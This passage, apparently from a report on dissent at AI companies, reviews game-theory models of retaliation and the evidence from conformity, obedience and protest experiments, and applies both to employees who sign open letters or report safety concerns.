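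The other nine signers can also threaten to resign if the employer dismisses anyone. If losing nine engineers would hurt the employer more than the letter does, it has no reason to carry out its threat to dismiss. But the employer may doubt them, because after a dismissal each would have to give up a job for someone who has already lost hers. It is more likely to believe them if they have offers from a rival, and less likely if most of their shares are unvested.

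An employer that doesn't know who signed can't use a ranking of signers. Suppose it knows only that a letter exists and dismisses one of the ten employees at random. Each of them then has a 10% chance of dismissal whether or not she signed. Once one person has signed, the others don't increase their risk by joining.

### Punishing whoever speaks first

An employer can also rank people by when they spoke. Jehiel and Leduc show that if a punisher can commit to punishing whoever acts first, a single punishment is enough to deter a whole population, provided everyone fears it. The punishment needn't be quick, as long as people expect it to come eventually and care about the future. Without that commitment, there are also stable outcomes in which several people act before anyone stops them.

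An employer that can dismiss only one signer, chosen at random, has a reason to wait, because the threat still deters people while it is unused. Suppose employees of a large company decide one after another whether to sign a letter, and each can see how many have already signed. If signing is again worth $150,000 to each employee and dismissal means a $1 million loss, Jehiel and Leduc's formula limits the letter to five names. A seventh signer would face an expected loss of $143,000 and would sign, as would everyone after her, so the employer would dismiss someone as soon as the sixth name appeared. The sixth employee foresees this and doesn't sign, because a one-in-six chance of dismissal gives her an expected loss of $167,000.

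A more powerful employer might tolerate a longer letter. If it could dismiss two people at once, the limit would rise to twelve, because the threat of dismissal would stay effective for longer and the employer could delay carrying it out.

The limit depends on employees knowing how many people have signed. If they don't, the employer may hesitate to punish signers even when the letter has grown too large, since everyone would learn from a dismissal that it had used its only threat. Sooner or later employees guess that there are enough signers to make joining safe, and nearly all of them join. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that the punisher could benefit if an independent source published the true number. A public tally can therefore hurt organisers while it is small, even though they need it later to show people that joining has become safe.

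### When it pays to make an example of someone

The discussion so far has assumed that the employer is willing to carry out its threats, but dismissing a critic can bring bad press, put off recruits and lead colleagues to resign. Jehiel and Leduc find that if each punishment hurts the punisher more than it helps and can't halt the movement, the punisher will always prefer to wait for the next dissenter, and so it deters nobody. Costs that the punisher would pay whether or not it punished anyone do not weaken its threats in this way, as Chassang and colleagues point out about auditors on a fixed salary. By the same logic, staff should take threats more seriously from a company with its own investigators than from one that must hire a law firm for every case.

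Game theorists call a version of this problem the chain-store paradox. A chain with shops in 20 towns faces a possible competitor in each, one after another. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to scare off, so it will share. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore wouldn't deter the last competitor, so the competitor in the nineteenth town has nothing to fear either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Yet real companies do start price wars to scare off rivals.

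In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a solution. They assumed that competitors think the chain might be the kind of company that always fights. An ordinary chain then gains by fighting in the early towns, because each fight keeps competitors thinking it might be that kind.

Suppose each public critic costs an employer $3 million, and dismissing her costs another $2 million without undoing the criticism. An employer considering only her case would keep her. But if dismissing her keeps even one later critic quiet, the employer spends $2 million to save $3 million. With the values used above, a critic speaks only if she thinks her chance of dismissal is below 15%. The last potential critic stays quiet only if she thinks there is at least a 15% chance that her employer is the kind that always punishes. In Kreps and Wilson's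 model, a suspicion of only 0.15², or 2.25%, is enough to silence the next critic when two potential critics remain, and about 1 in 13,000 is enough when five remain.

The employer therefore has most to gain from punishing the first person to dissent, when the largest number of people have yet to decide whether to join. If it visibly spares one critic, everyone learns that it doesn't always punish, and in the model this destroys its reputation for punishing dissent. Real employees might conclude less from this, because they might suspect that it spared the critic only because she was famous or hard to replace.

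Dismissing a critic can leave the employer worse off if the dismissal is expensive or angers colleagues. If bad press and lost recruits raise the cost to $10 million, the employer has to deter at least four later critics to benefit. If anger raises the value colleagues place on speaking out from $150,000 to $400,000, they will accept up to a 40% risk of losing $1 million, and the employer may get more dissent even though its staff are more afraid.

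### How outsiders can protect an informant

Many dissenters need a board, a regulator or a journalist to believe them, often without documents they can show. An outsider who acts on every report may put them in danger. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an official who relies on an informant to decide when to intervene against someone who can retaliate. If the official intervenes only after a complaint, the intervention reveals that the informant complained. The wrongdoer can then keep the informant silent by threatening to retaliate after any intervention.

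The remedy is to make interventions a less reliable sign of a complaint. Suppose a regulator inspects 30% of the AI companies where an engineer has complained and 10% of those where nobody has. If engineers complain at one company in ten, only a quarter of inspections follow a complaint. A manager who retaliated after every inspection would usually be punishing someone who had said nothing. An engineer who stays silent would also face a 10% risk of retaliation, so complaining would raise her risk by 20 percentage points, rather than the 100 points it would if the regulator inspected after every complaint and never otherwise.

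But the regulator then ignores 70% of complaints and spends most of its inspections on companies nobody complained about. An earlier version of the paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), suggests starting with a policy that gets people to complain, then scaling up enforcement without making an inspection a stronger sign that someone complained. The regulator in the example could later inspect 60% of companies with a complaint and 20% of those without, and a quarter of its inspections would still follow a complaint. This protects an engineer only if the inspectors don't ask about a test that she alone knew of.

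### Accusations that come one after another

When several people have a complaint about the same employer, each may wait for somebody else to go first. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, analysed this behaviour in sexual misconduct cases that lack hard evidence. In their model, the authorities act only if two people accuse the same person. True and false accusers have the same costs and would gain equally from an arrest. They differ only in that a true victim is more likely to have a fellow victim than a false accuser is to have a fellow false accuser.

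An accuser who waits can stay silent if nobody else comes forward, and so avoid the consequences of speaking. But speaking at once may encourage a second accuser, who is much more willing to speak second than first. Lee and Suen show that this encouragement matters more to true victims, because they are more likely to have someone to encourage. Suppose a true victim has a 60% chance of having a counterpart and a false accuser has a 20% chance, and neither cares how soon the accused is arrested. By their equations, 45% of true victims then speak at once, compared with 17% of false accusers. Outsiders are therefore right to give more weight to prompt accusations.

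The table shows how much more, for an outsider who initially puts the chance of guilt at 20% and thinks true and false accusers are equally common.

| Accusations made | Increase in the odds of guilt | New probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 2.0 times | 34% |
| One prompt, then one delayed | 5.2 times | 57% |
| Two prompt | 7.9 times | 66% |

At an AI company, the corresponding assumption would be that an employer that ignored one team's warning probably ignored another's. Delay may mean something different there, because an engineer who waits until her shares vest or until she has left the company has an obvious reason unrelated to whether her claim is true. Outsiders could be wrong to discount her account for being late.

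### Why coordinated reports carry less weight

Suppose an engineer raises an alarm 40% of the time when a product is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't. Her alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four, so an outsider who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to 31%. If a second, equally reliable engineer independently raises an alarm, the two alarms multiply the odds by 16, and the outsider should raise the estimate to 64%.

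Suppose there is an even chance that the second engineer repeats whatever the first one says. Both then raise the alarm 28% of the time if the product is dangerous and 5.5% of the time if it is safe. Two alarms multiply the odds of danger by only about 5, which raises the outsider's estimate of the probability of danger to 36%. The second alarm adds five percentage points, compared with 33 if the engineers judge independently.

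Fear of retaliation encourages this kind of dependence. In Pei and Strulovici (2020), *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, witnesses face a greater risk of retaliation if their accusation fails, so each wants to accuse when the others do. The paper models a judge who asks only whether the accused has committed at least one offence, and a conviction that brings a heavy penalty. With two witnesses, the judge ends up convicting only if both accuse. The offender can then get away with one offence but not two, and so commits at most one. A witness to that offence has reason to think the other witness saw nothing and won't back her up. A witness who saw nothing has reason to suspect that the other did see something, which makes a false accusation safer. With more witnesses, each is more likely to accuse, but the judge learns less from all their reports together.

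Lee and Suen reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that the existence of one true victim makes a second more likely, whereas Pei and Strulovici's model assumes it makes a second less likely. Which assumption fits an AI company depends on the misconduct. If managers skip safety tests on every product, several teams will notice, and each engineer can reasonably expect support. If they conceal a single incident, only one engineer may know, and she could easily end up with no one to support her. Pei and Strulovici find that witnesses' reports become much more informative if the judge considers each alleged offence separately. A journalist can do something similar by checking what each source personally saw before counting how many sources agree.

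Employees who sign a joint letter spread the risk of dismissal, but readers can't tell how many of them saw the problem for themselves. The lower risk also makes each signature less convincing. Someone who gives up $1 million to make a claim probably believes it, while someone with an expected loss of $3,000 may sign because her friends did. A long list of signatures is still good evidence that many employees are willing to back the complaint, which may be all a letter about company policy needs to show.

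For claims of fact, dissenters can keep some of both advantages by each writing a dated account before discussing what happened, then publishing the accounts together. An information escrow, which holds a report until a matching one arrives, also keeps accounts separate. But Lee and Suen calculate that two reports released this way are less credible than two made openly. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee told the American Economic Association. In their model, true accusers speak sooner than false ones because they hope to bring a second witness forward, which a sealed report can't do.

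## Laboratory experiments on allies, obedience and silence

Lee and Suen's model depends on people being more willing to speak second than first. Psychologists have tested similar ideas since the 1950s. They put someone in a room where everyone else is wrong, or where the person in charge wants something wrong done, and vary how many others object. Nobody in these experiments can fire the participants, and those who stay quiet do so mostly out of embarrassment, self-doubt, deference and the hope that somebody else will act.

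### One ally against a majority

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male students looked at a line and said aloud which of three others matched its length. All but one student in each group secretly worked for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, these confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

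A small majority was enough to sway participants. Their error rate was 3.6% against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. It changed little with more opponents, even 15.

But the majority did need to be unanimous. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. They liked this partner but denied that he had made them more independent. A partner who gave wrong answers could also help. When he chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's choice, participants' errors fell to 9%. When his answer lay between the majority's and the correct one, he helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third. By analogy, a critic whom colleagues consider alarmist could still make it easier for them to voice a milder objection.

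The textbook chapter *Conformity* describes a 1971 experiment by Allen and Levine in which participants conformed less when they had an ally, even one who wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines very well. His answers were poor evidence about the lines, so he must have helped mainly because the participant was no longer alone in disagreeing. A board or a journalist has to ask whether a dissenter is reliable, but a colleague who already agrees with her may only need to know that someone else does too.

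Asch also tested the effect of losing a partner. While a partner answered correctly for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, participants began to make errors about as often as people who had never had a partner. In another version the partner left the room, supposedly to meet the dean, and errors rose less. This suggests that an employee who signs a letter and then withdraws her name weakens her colleagues' dissent more than one who signs and then leaves the company. But Asch's partner left for a harmless reason, and participants might have reacted differently if they had seen him removed for his answers.

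Later researchers have found much the same effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. They also ran their own experiment with 210 participants recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each participant was placed among five confederates, and the error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% among participants who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, so most of the effect remained despite the small payment.

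The same participants then answered five political questions aloud. The share who said that Swiss trade unions should have more power was 72% when the confederates said so and 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. These questions are closer to a dispute over a military contract than line lengths are, because measurement can't settle them. However, the participants may not have cared much about them, and the experiment can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who hid their views.

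### When two others refuse an order

Asch's participants faced pressure only from their peers, whereas an employee who dissents usually also defies a manager. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, studied defiance of authority with men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area. An experimenter told each man to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, starting at 15 volts and rising in 30 steps to 450. The learner, a confederate who received no real shocks, first protested vehemently at 150 volts, and the experimenter insisted that the participant continue. Of 40 men who faced the experimenter alone, 26 continued to 450 volts.

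Milgram then put another 40 men in a team with two confederates. One confederate refused to continue after the 150-volt shock and the other after the 210-volt shock. Only four of these participants went to the end. Milgram's counts of where people stopped show how the effect built up:

| Last shock given | Participants alone | Participants with two refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 volts or less | 7 | 4 |
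| 165 to 195 volts | 1 | 9 |
| 210 volts | 0 | 12 |
| 225 to 435 volts | 6 | 11 |
| 450 volts (full obedience) | 26 | 4 |

The first refusal had no immediate visible effect. In the team version, 36 of the 40 men continued past 150 volts, compared with 33 of the 40 who were alone. Over the next three steps, nine men in the team version stopped, compared with one of those who were alone. Then the second confederate refused, and 12 participants stopped immediately. These 12 seem to have had a threshold of two in Granovetter's sense, although the second refusal also left them alone at the switches, which may have made them feel more responsible for the learner.

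In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger ran a partial replication that seemed to contradict Milgram's result. For ethical reasons he ended each session once it was clear whether the participant would go past 150 volts. Of the participants who were alone, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 63% of those who had first watched one confederate refuse. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

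Burger's early stopping point may explain much of the gap. Milgram's participants followed the refusers only after 150 volts, so if he had also stopped there, he too would have concluded that a refusal made no difference. Miller's (2009) commentary on Burger's study points out that Burger also used one refuser instead of two, staged the refusal less dramatically, and placed it before the participant had given any shocks. Burger had expected the early refusal to make disobedience easier, but it may have come too early to help participants who had not yet done anything to regret.

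Miller also suspects that Burger's participants felt too little moral conflict to look for a way out. Burger had excluded well over half of his volunteers, partly to avoid distressing people who might react badly. He also told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50, so they may have learned little from seeing someone refuse. Miller thinks the two studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. Their results are consistent with one refuser having a weak or delayed effect and a second having a much stronger one, but neither study compared one refuser with two under otherwise equal conditions.

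Milgram suggested eight reasons why seeing others refuse led participants to stop. Some may not have considered stopping until they saw someone do it, and others may have thought it would look bizarre. The refusers also stayed in the room, so anyone who carried on had to do so in front of people who disapproved. Another reason was that participants saw almost nothing bad happen to the refusers. An employer can remove that reassurance by dismissing the first person who refuses, but Milgram did not run a version in which refusers were punished.

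Milgram also ran a version in which both confederates obeyed throughout and told anyone who hesitated to carry on. In it, 29 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, only three more than when participants were alone. Milgram thought that anyone who would give in to peers had already given in to the experimenter. If the same is true of employees, a compliant colleague adds little to the pressure from a manager, while a colleague who refuses can relieve a lot of it.

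Few of Milgram's participants recognised how much the refusers had influenced them. Of the 36 who stopped, 27 said they would have done so anyway, and only four were sure that the refusers had made the difference. Only 14 of 40 participants stopped when they were alone, so about half of those 27 were probably wrong. Similarly, a researcher who resigns after a colleague does and says the colleague's departure had no influence could be sincere but mistaken.

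### Seeing a refusal and hearing about one

Most employees learn of dissent from a news story or a message rather than by watching it happen. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) tested whether this difference matters with 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each of six versions of an experiment. An experimenter asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others for 72 hours of sensory deprivation. He said that 24 hours of it had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that the message must not mention any negative effects. The request resembles asking an employee to promote a product while hiding its test results.

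When students were alone with the experimenter, 21% refused. When two confederates in the room objected and refused, 76% of students refused too. In another version, the experimenter mentioned that some people had refused, including the previous student, and the student also saw a note on the computer about the previous student's refusal. In that version 26% refused, and the difference from 21% could be due to chance.

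Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that a refusal seen in person is more vivid than one heard about, and that students who obeyed in front of the refusers had to face their disapproval. An engineer who reads that a stranger in another office has resigned is more like the 26% group. A public letter with hundreds of names may have more effect, because it is much stronger evidence of dissent than an experimenter's remark about one unnamed student. Still, the result suggests that organisers should have someone from each team speak to that team in person rather than rely on press coverage.

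Some of the students who refused had no moral objection. One said they would have wanted to write the message, but "the two girls did not want to". People like this make a protest larger, but they would presumably obey if the others did, as Asch's participants gave in once their partner deserted them.

Students were also more likely to refuse if they had just refused something else. In one version a professor first asked them to help him frame a colleague for defamation. Nearly all refused, and 42% of those who did then refused to write the message, twice the rate among students asked only to write it. An employee who has already declined to sign off on a misleading test report might find it easier to object to a product launch.

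### What people predict they will do

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo gave 100 of their students a written description of the experiment and asked what they would do. 86% said they would refuse, about four times the share of participants who actually refused when alone. The question may have hinted that something was wrong with the request. The students reading the description also had no experimenter standing in front of them and expecting an answer.

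Bocchiaro had found an even larger gap between predicted and actual behaviour in an earlier experiment. In it, 149 Dutch students could obey a similar request, refuse it or report the experimenter to a higher authority. 77% obeyed, 14% refused and 9% reported him. Among 138 other people who only predicted what they would do, 4% expected to obey and nearly two thirds expected to report him.

An organiser who asks 100 colleagues whether they would sign a letter could therefore get 80 sincere promises but far fewer signatures. Surveys of whether employees would report wrongdoing have the same weakness. Employees who are sure they would have spoken up may also misjudge a silent colleague, concluding that she approves of what the company is doing when most of them would have stayed silent too.

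### When everyone waits for someone else

In one of their 1968 bystander experiments, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had participants fill in questionnaires while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each person had been as likely to report it as someone alone, about 98% of the groups would have done so.

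The usual explanation is that each person saw the others calmly filling in forms and decided that the smoke was probably harmless, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. The participants had no boss to fear and almost nothing to lose by reporting the smoke. Similarly, everyone on a testing team could notice a model behaving strangely and take the others' silence as a sign that the behavior doesn't matter, even at a company that welcomes such reports.

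In a second experiment, participants overheard another person having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went to help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four other people could hear it too. Participants in the larger group probably felt less responsible because someone else could help. They are unlikely to have been misled by the others' calm, since they couldn't see how the others were reacting. This is close to free riding, though probably not a deliberate calculation. A concern known to one engineer may therefore reach management sooner than a concern known to ten.

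These bystanders did nothing, whereas the confederates in Asch's and Milgram's experiments openly disagreed. A crowd of people who know about a problem and say nothing is therefore likely to discourage an employee from speaking up, while even one or two people who object are likely to encourage it.

Changing what a whole group treats as normal takes more people. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an online experiment with groups of 20 to 30. Participants worked in changing pairs and earned money when both chose the same name for a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, a minority of confederates began insisting on a different one. Minorities of less than about 25% failed to change the group's choice, while larger ones succeeded.

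The 25% tipping point is specific to the game. In the researchers' model, it rises if players remember more past rounds. The players also had no reason to prefer one name over another, and nobody punished them for switching. The finding could apply to small habits, such as whether people at a launch meeting ask to see the safety tests. Six persistent people might establish that habit in a team of 24 if managers don't mind either way, but the experiment isn't evidence that 25% would be enough when managers object.

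### When the dissenter has a job to lose

Milgram paid his participants $4.50 when they arrived and told them that nothing they did would affect the payment. The Palermo students received €4. Participants who refused faced only a few awkward minutes, so these experiments can't show whether larger numbers protect people from dismissal or whether punishing the first dissenter silences everyone else. They also didn't test whether employers tighten their rules after a protest, or whether dissenters do better when they have lawyers and job offers. They do support two of the ways in which early dissent can encourage more, by revealing that others agree and by making objecting look normal. The seizure experiment is evidence for an opposite effect, in which people do less because others could act.

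Most participants also faced strangers, and it isn't clear how colleagues would differ. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that at one of the three colleges used, the confederates were often acquaintances of the participant and sometimes friends. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication in which participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Employees may therefore feel more pressure from teammates than from strangers. But Franzen and Mader suggest that people may tolerate disagreement better among friends.

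An Asch session lasted about 20 minutes. An employee can spend weeks thinking about a letter and discussing it with a lawyer, which should make her less likely to give in out of surprise. But she also has to work with the same people afterwards, and her employer could block a promotion even years later.

The facts are also harder to judge at work. Asch's participants could see which line was right, and they resisted the majority more when it was more obviously wrong. The danger of an AI model isn't visible in the same way. An engineer who finds that eight capable colleagues disagree with her about it has good reason to doubt herself, and if she stays quiet, they may have persuaded her rather than intimidated her. A colleague who independently reaches her conclusion could therefore help her more than Asch's partner helped his participants, because the agreement gives her evidence that she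 is right as well as moral support.

The value of an ally should also depend on how much the employer can take away. In the report's first example, the lone critic faced an expected cost of $2.2 million, of which only $200,000 was the social cost of colleagues' coldness. If an ally cut that social cost by three quarters, as a partner did with errors in Asch's experiment, but left the risk of dismissal unchanged, her expected cost would fall by only 7%, to $2.05 million. If she instead asked an awkward question at a staff meeting, with a 1% chance of a $4 million loss and the same social cost, an ally would reduce her expected cost from $240,000 to $90,000. A single sympathetic colleague may therefore be enough for an employee to raise a concern inside the company, but not to take it to a newspaper.

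## Field experiments on whether people join when others act

An employee deciding whether to speak to a newspaper can't see what her colleagues will do and has to guess. Field experiments come closer to her position than most laboratory experiments, because participants hear about people who aren't present and then decide whether to join a real march, knock on doors for a party or go against a custom. Learning about others made some participants more willing to act and some less.

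### How the experiments work

To test whether people are more likely to act when they expect others to, researchers ask participants to guess how many others will act or hold some opinion, often paying a bonus for accurate guesses. They then tell some participants, chosen at random, the true figure and compare what they do with what the rest do. Asking protesters whether they expected a crowd would reveal little, because someone who has decided to march may convince herself that others will too, and someone whose friends are marching also learns from them where to meet.

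The same turnout figure can affect people in opposite ways. If 17% of students plan to march, a student who guessed 5% learns that the crowd will be larger than she thought, while one who guessed 40% learns that it will be smaller. If both react, their reactions could cancel out in the average. Researchers therefore analyze people who guessed too low separately from those who guessed too high.

### Students who left the marching to others

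Cantoni and colleagues used this design before Hong Kong's march of 1 July 2016, an annual protest against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the march, 17% of the students they surveyed at one university said they would go or probably would. The day before it, the researchers gave this figure to two thirds of their 1,234 participants. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone who had gone. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

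| Earlier guess | Learned the true figure | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of turnout by about 4.5 percentage points after learning the figure, and became less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points and became more likely to march. Both groups acted as if other people's marching were a substitute for their own.

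Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the percentages are based on very few people. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, as they would if students were free riding, and chance would not often produce that pattern. The students were probably not trying to please the researchers either, because a student who took the figure as a hint would have been more likely to march, or say she had, on learning that many others planned to.

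Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A march needs a big enough crowd to impress the government, and a student who expects that crowd anyway can stay home. Students also thought the authorities were more likely to crack down on a larger march. And a student who wants to be known as a committed democrat gains more from joining a small march than a large one.

A larger group can put each member at more risk if its size makes retaliation more likely. Suppose an employer has a 1% chance of retaliating against a letter with 20 signers and a 50% chance of retaliating against one with 500, and retaliation means dismissing five signers at random. Each signer's risk of dismissal is then 0.25% on the short letter and 0.5% on the long one. Cantoni and colleagues expect larger numbers to be more reassuring where the authorities suppress every protest, because a bigger crowd then spreads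 the punishment without making it more likely. By the same reasoning, numbers should reassure employees more at a company that punishes all dissent than at one that tolerates some.

### Party supporters who knocked on fewer doors

In *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) studied 1,411 supporters of a large party in a Western European country. About eight weeks before a national election, the party emailed them a survey, and none of them knew it contained an experiment. Half learned that 37% of party members in an earlier survey planned to go canvassing. This surprised most of them, as the median guess was 10%.

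Supporters who learned the figure planned about one day less of canvassing than the others, who planned four days. Up to the election, they knocked on an average of 13 fewer doors, 38% below the others' average of 35. The party's phone app recorded the visits, so the result doesn't depend on what people remembered or admitted. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 27 doors. The party had expected the opposite reaction and had been sending emails that said "Everybody goes from door to door!"

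The fall came mainly from people with weak ties to the party, such as those who had never canvassed or had joined recently. Supporters with strong ties showed no clear reaction. In another survey, many supporters said they would do less because others were doing more. Among those who said they would do more, common reasons were enjoyment and their identity as party supporters.

These explanations suggest that people stop when they no longer feel needed. But *Political Activists Are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives* reports that telling party activists how well canvassing works did not make them do more of it over the next two weeks. In another experiment, telling activists that canvassing could help their careers had no effect over four weeks. Perhaps activists care whether enough people are helping but don't calculate how much each door they knock on matters. If so, an organiser who needs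 50 more signatures might get more of them by saying so than by arguing that open letters work.

### Opposite reactions at the same demonstrations

Free riding is not universal, even within one country. Before two demonstrations by the far-right party AfD in Germany, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 potential protesters. Some supported the AfD and others the left-wing counter-demonstrations. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for each side, such as 10,000 or 5,000 people in Berlin.

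A high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, a relative fall of 15%. It made left-wing supporters 5.8 points more likely to say they would go, a relative rise of 23%. Forecasts for the opposing side changed neither group's plans.

The researchers measured these intentions immediately after showing the forecasts. They checked behaviour only by asking participants for photographs of themselves at the demonstrations. A few people in Berlin sent one, but nobody in Erfurt did. Among left-wing participants in Berlin, those who had seen the high forecast were more likely to send a photograph. The evidence on AfD supporters' behaviour was inconclusive.

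The left-wing supporters knew more people who protested and were more likely to find protests fun. Their events offered club music and a pop concert, while the AfD's consisted of speeches. In a national survey about the Berlin events, 43% of people said they would praise the counter-demonstrators, compared with 20% for the AfD's demonstrators. A larger crowd brings more attention, which people welcome if they expect praise. An AI employee who expects colleagues to admire a letter's signers might likewise find a long list of names attractive, while one who expects contempt might prefer to let others sign.

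### What happens the following year

Each of these experiments concerns a single event, but a dispute inside a company can produce several letters. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, followed 849 students at the same Hong Kong university through two annual marches. The researchers offered some students HK$350, about US$45, to collect information on crowd size at the July 2017 march, which required them to attend. Other students got a similar offer to count passengers at metro stations. The researchers also varied the share of each student's classmates (those in the same subject and year) who received the offer to attend the march.

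The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 1%. It made little difference whether classmates had received it too. A year later, with no payment on offer, students who had received it were still about 5 points more likely to march than other students, but the average concealed a large difference:

- Where three quarters of the classmates had also received the offer, it raised attendance in 2018 by about 8 points.
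- Where half had received it, the increase was about 3 points.
- Where almost no classmates had received it, there was no increase, and attendance may even have fallen.

Students in the groups with many offers more often reported new or closer friendships with politically active people. Over 40% of the students in these groups who intended to march in 2018 did so, by far the highest rate in the study. Changes in political opinion explained little of the effect. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that friends made marching more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

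Classmates who had not received the offer did not become more likely to march in either year, even when many around them had gone. A first protest may therefore prepare participants for the next one without drawing in those who watched. This gives organisers a reason to recruit several people from the same team, who can keep meeting afterwards. Their employer could undo the effect by dismissing or separating them, which did not happen to the students.

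### When neighbours approve more than people think

The results look quite different when researchers reveal opinions instead of plans to act. Saudi husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

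The researchers told half the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told the number, 23% chose the service, and the rate was 9 percentage points higher among those who were told. Among men who had underestimated support, learning the number raised the rate from 21% to about 33%. It made no difference among the other men.

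Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. According to the husbands, 16% of wives whose husbands had learned the number had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Wives in the first group were also more likely to have had an interview (6% compared with 1%). More of them had jobs too, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment, about 300 women chose between a one-day survey job at home and a better-paid version in shopping malls. Learning that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's work raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for the mall job from 15% to 26%.

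Whether people misjudge one another's views can depend on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but questions about how a woman's job affects her family produced markedly different patterns. Similarly, a company's staff could misjudge how many colleagues oppose military contracts in general but correctly estimate how many would cancel a particular one.

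### Reports to the police after #MeToo

In October 2017 a wave of public accusations of sexual abuse, known as #MeToo, spread across much of the world. The economists Ro'ee Levy and Martin Mattsson studied police reports from about 30 wealthy countries before and after it began. They compared sex crimes with other crimes, and countries where the movement attracted much interest with those where it attracted less. They estimated that #MeToo raised reports of sex crimes by about 10% in its first six months, and that the increase lasted at least 15 months.

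The estimate assumes that reports would have followed similar trends across countries without #MeToo, since countries weren't randomly assigned to it. The movement showed victims that others had spoken, gave them more reason to expect to be believed, and may have led some to recognise an experience as a crime. The study can't separate these effects. Still, more people took the serious and often painful step of reporting after others had spoken publicly, which fits Lee and Suen's argument that one accusation encourages the next.

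### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the participants had different reasons not to act. A Saudi husband who chose the job service gave up a gift card and risked his neighbours' disapproval. Learning that most of them approved removed much of that risk. The Hong Kong students faced an afternoon in the heat and some chance of arrest, and learning other students' plans reduced neither. Similarly, for an AI employee, learning colleagues' opinions mainly reduces the social harm *S*, not the chance of punishment *p*.

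It also matters whether someone else's act can replace your own. If a neighbour's wife finds work, your wife still doesn't earn a salary, and a stranger's police report doesn't lead to your attacker's arrest. But if another volunteer knocks on a door, nobody else needs to. This suggests that employees who each know of a different skipped safety test will behave more like #MeToo victims, while those who all object to the same contract will behave more like the marchers.

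Friends seem to reduce free riding. The Hong Kong students who learned the 17% figure probably already knew whether their close friends would march, so they learned mainly about distant acquaintances. The canvassers who cut back most had weak ties to their party. These comparisons are not conclusive, because people with strong ties may like canvassing more. The experiment with paid marchers is better evidence because the researchers randomly varied how many classmates received the offer, but the benefit appeared only a year later.

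None of the experiments took one group of people and separately varied the drawbacks of joining, whether one more person was needed, and whether friends were present, so it is unclear which of these matters most or what happens when they conflict.

### From students and party supporters to colleagues

A few thousand colleagues could badly misjudge one another's views even if they know one another. The average Saudi participant knew 15 of the other 29 men in his session, yet most participants underestimated the others' support for women working. Misperceptions were large among men who rarely discussed the subject and very small among those who often did. Publishing a staff poll should therefore have the most effect on a subject people avoid, and might have little effect at a company whose staff argue about the subject every day.

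Announcing that many people are signing a letter is riskier. Suppose 3,000 employees reacted like the Hong Kong students who had guessed too low. News of high turnout would cut the number of signers from about 104 to 41. If the employer then dismissed three of them at random, each signer's risk would be 7.3% instead of 2.9%. Employees who understood that each signer is safer when more people sign might sign to protect their friends. That motive would have been weaker for a student in a crowd of thousands.

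The canvassing results suggest that such an announcement is most likely to backfire with people who feel little connection to the organisers. A new employee in another office may conclude that her signature isn't needed, while someone whose whole team has signed may want to join them. An organiser could publish the total and still personally ask the people on each team who haven't signed.

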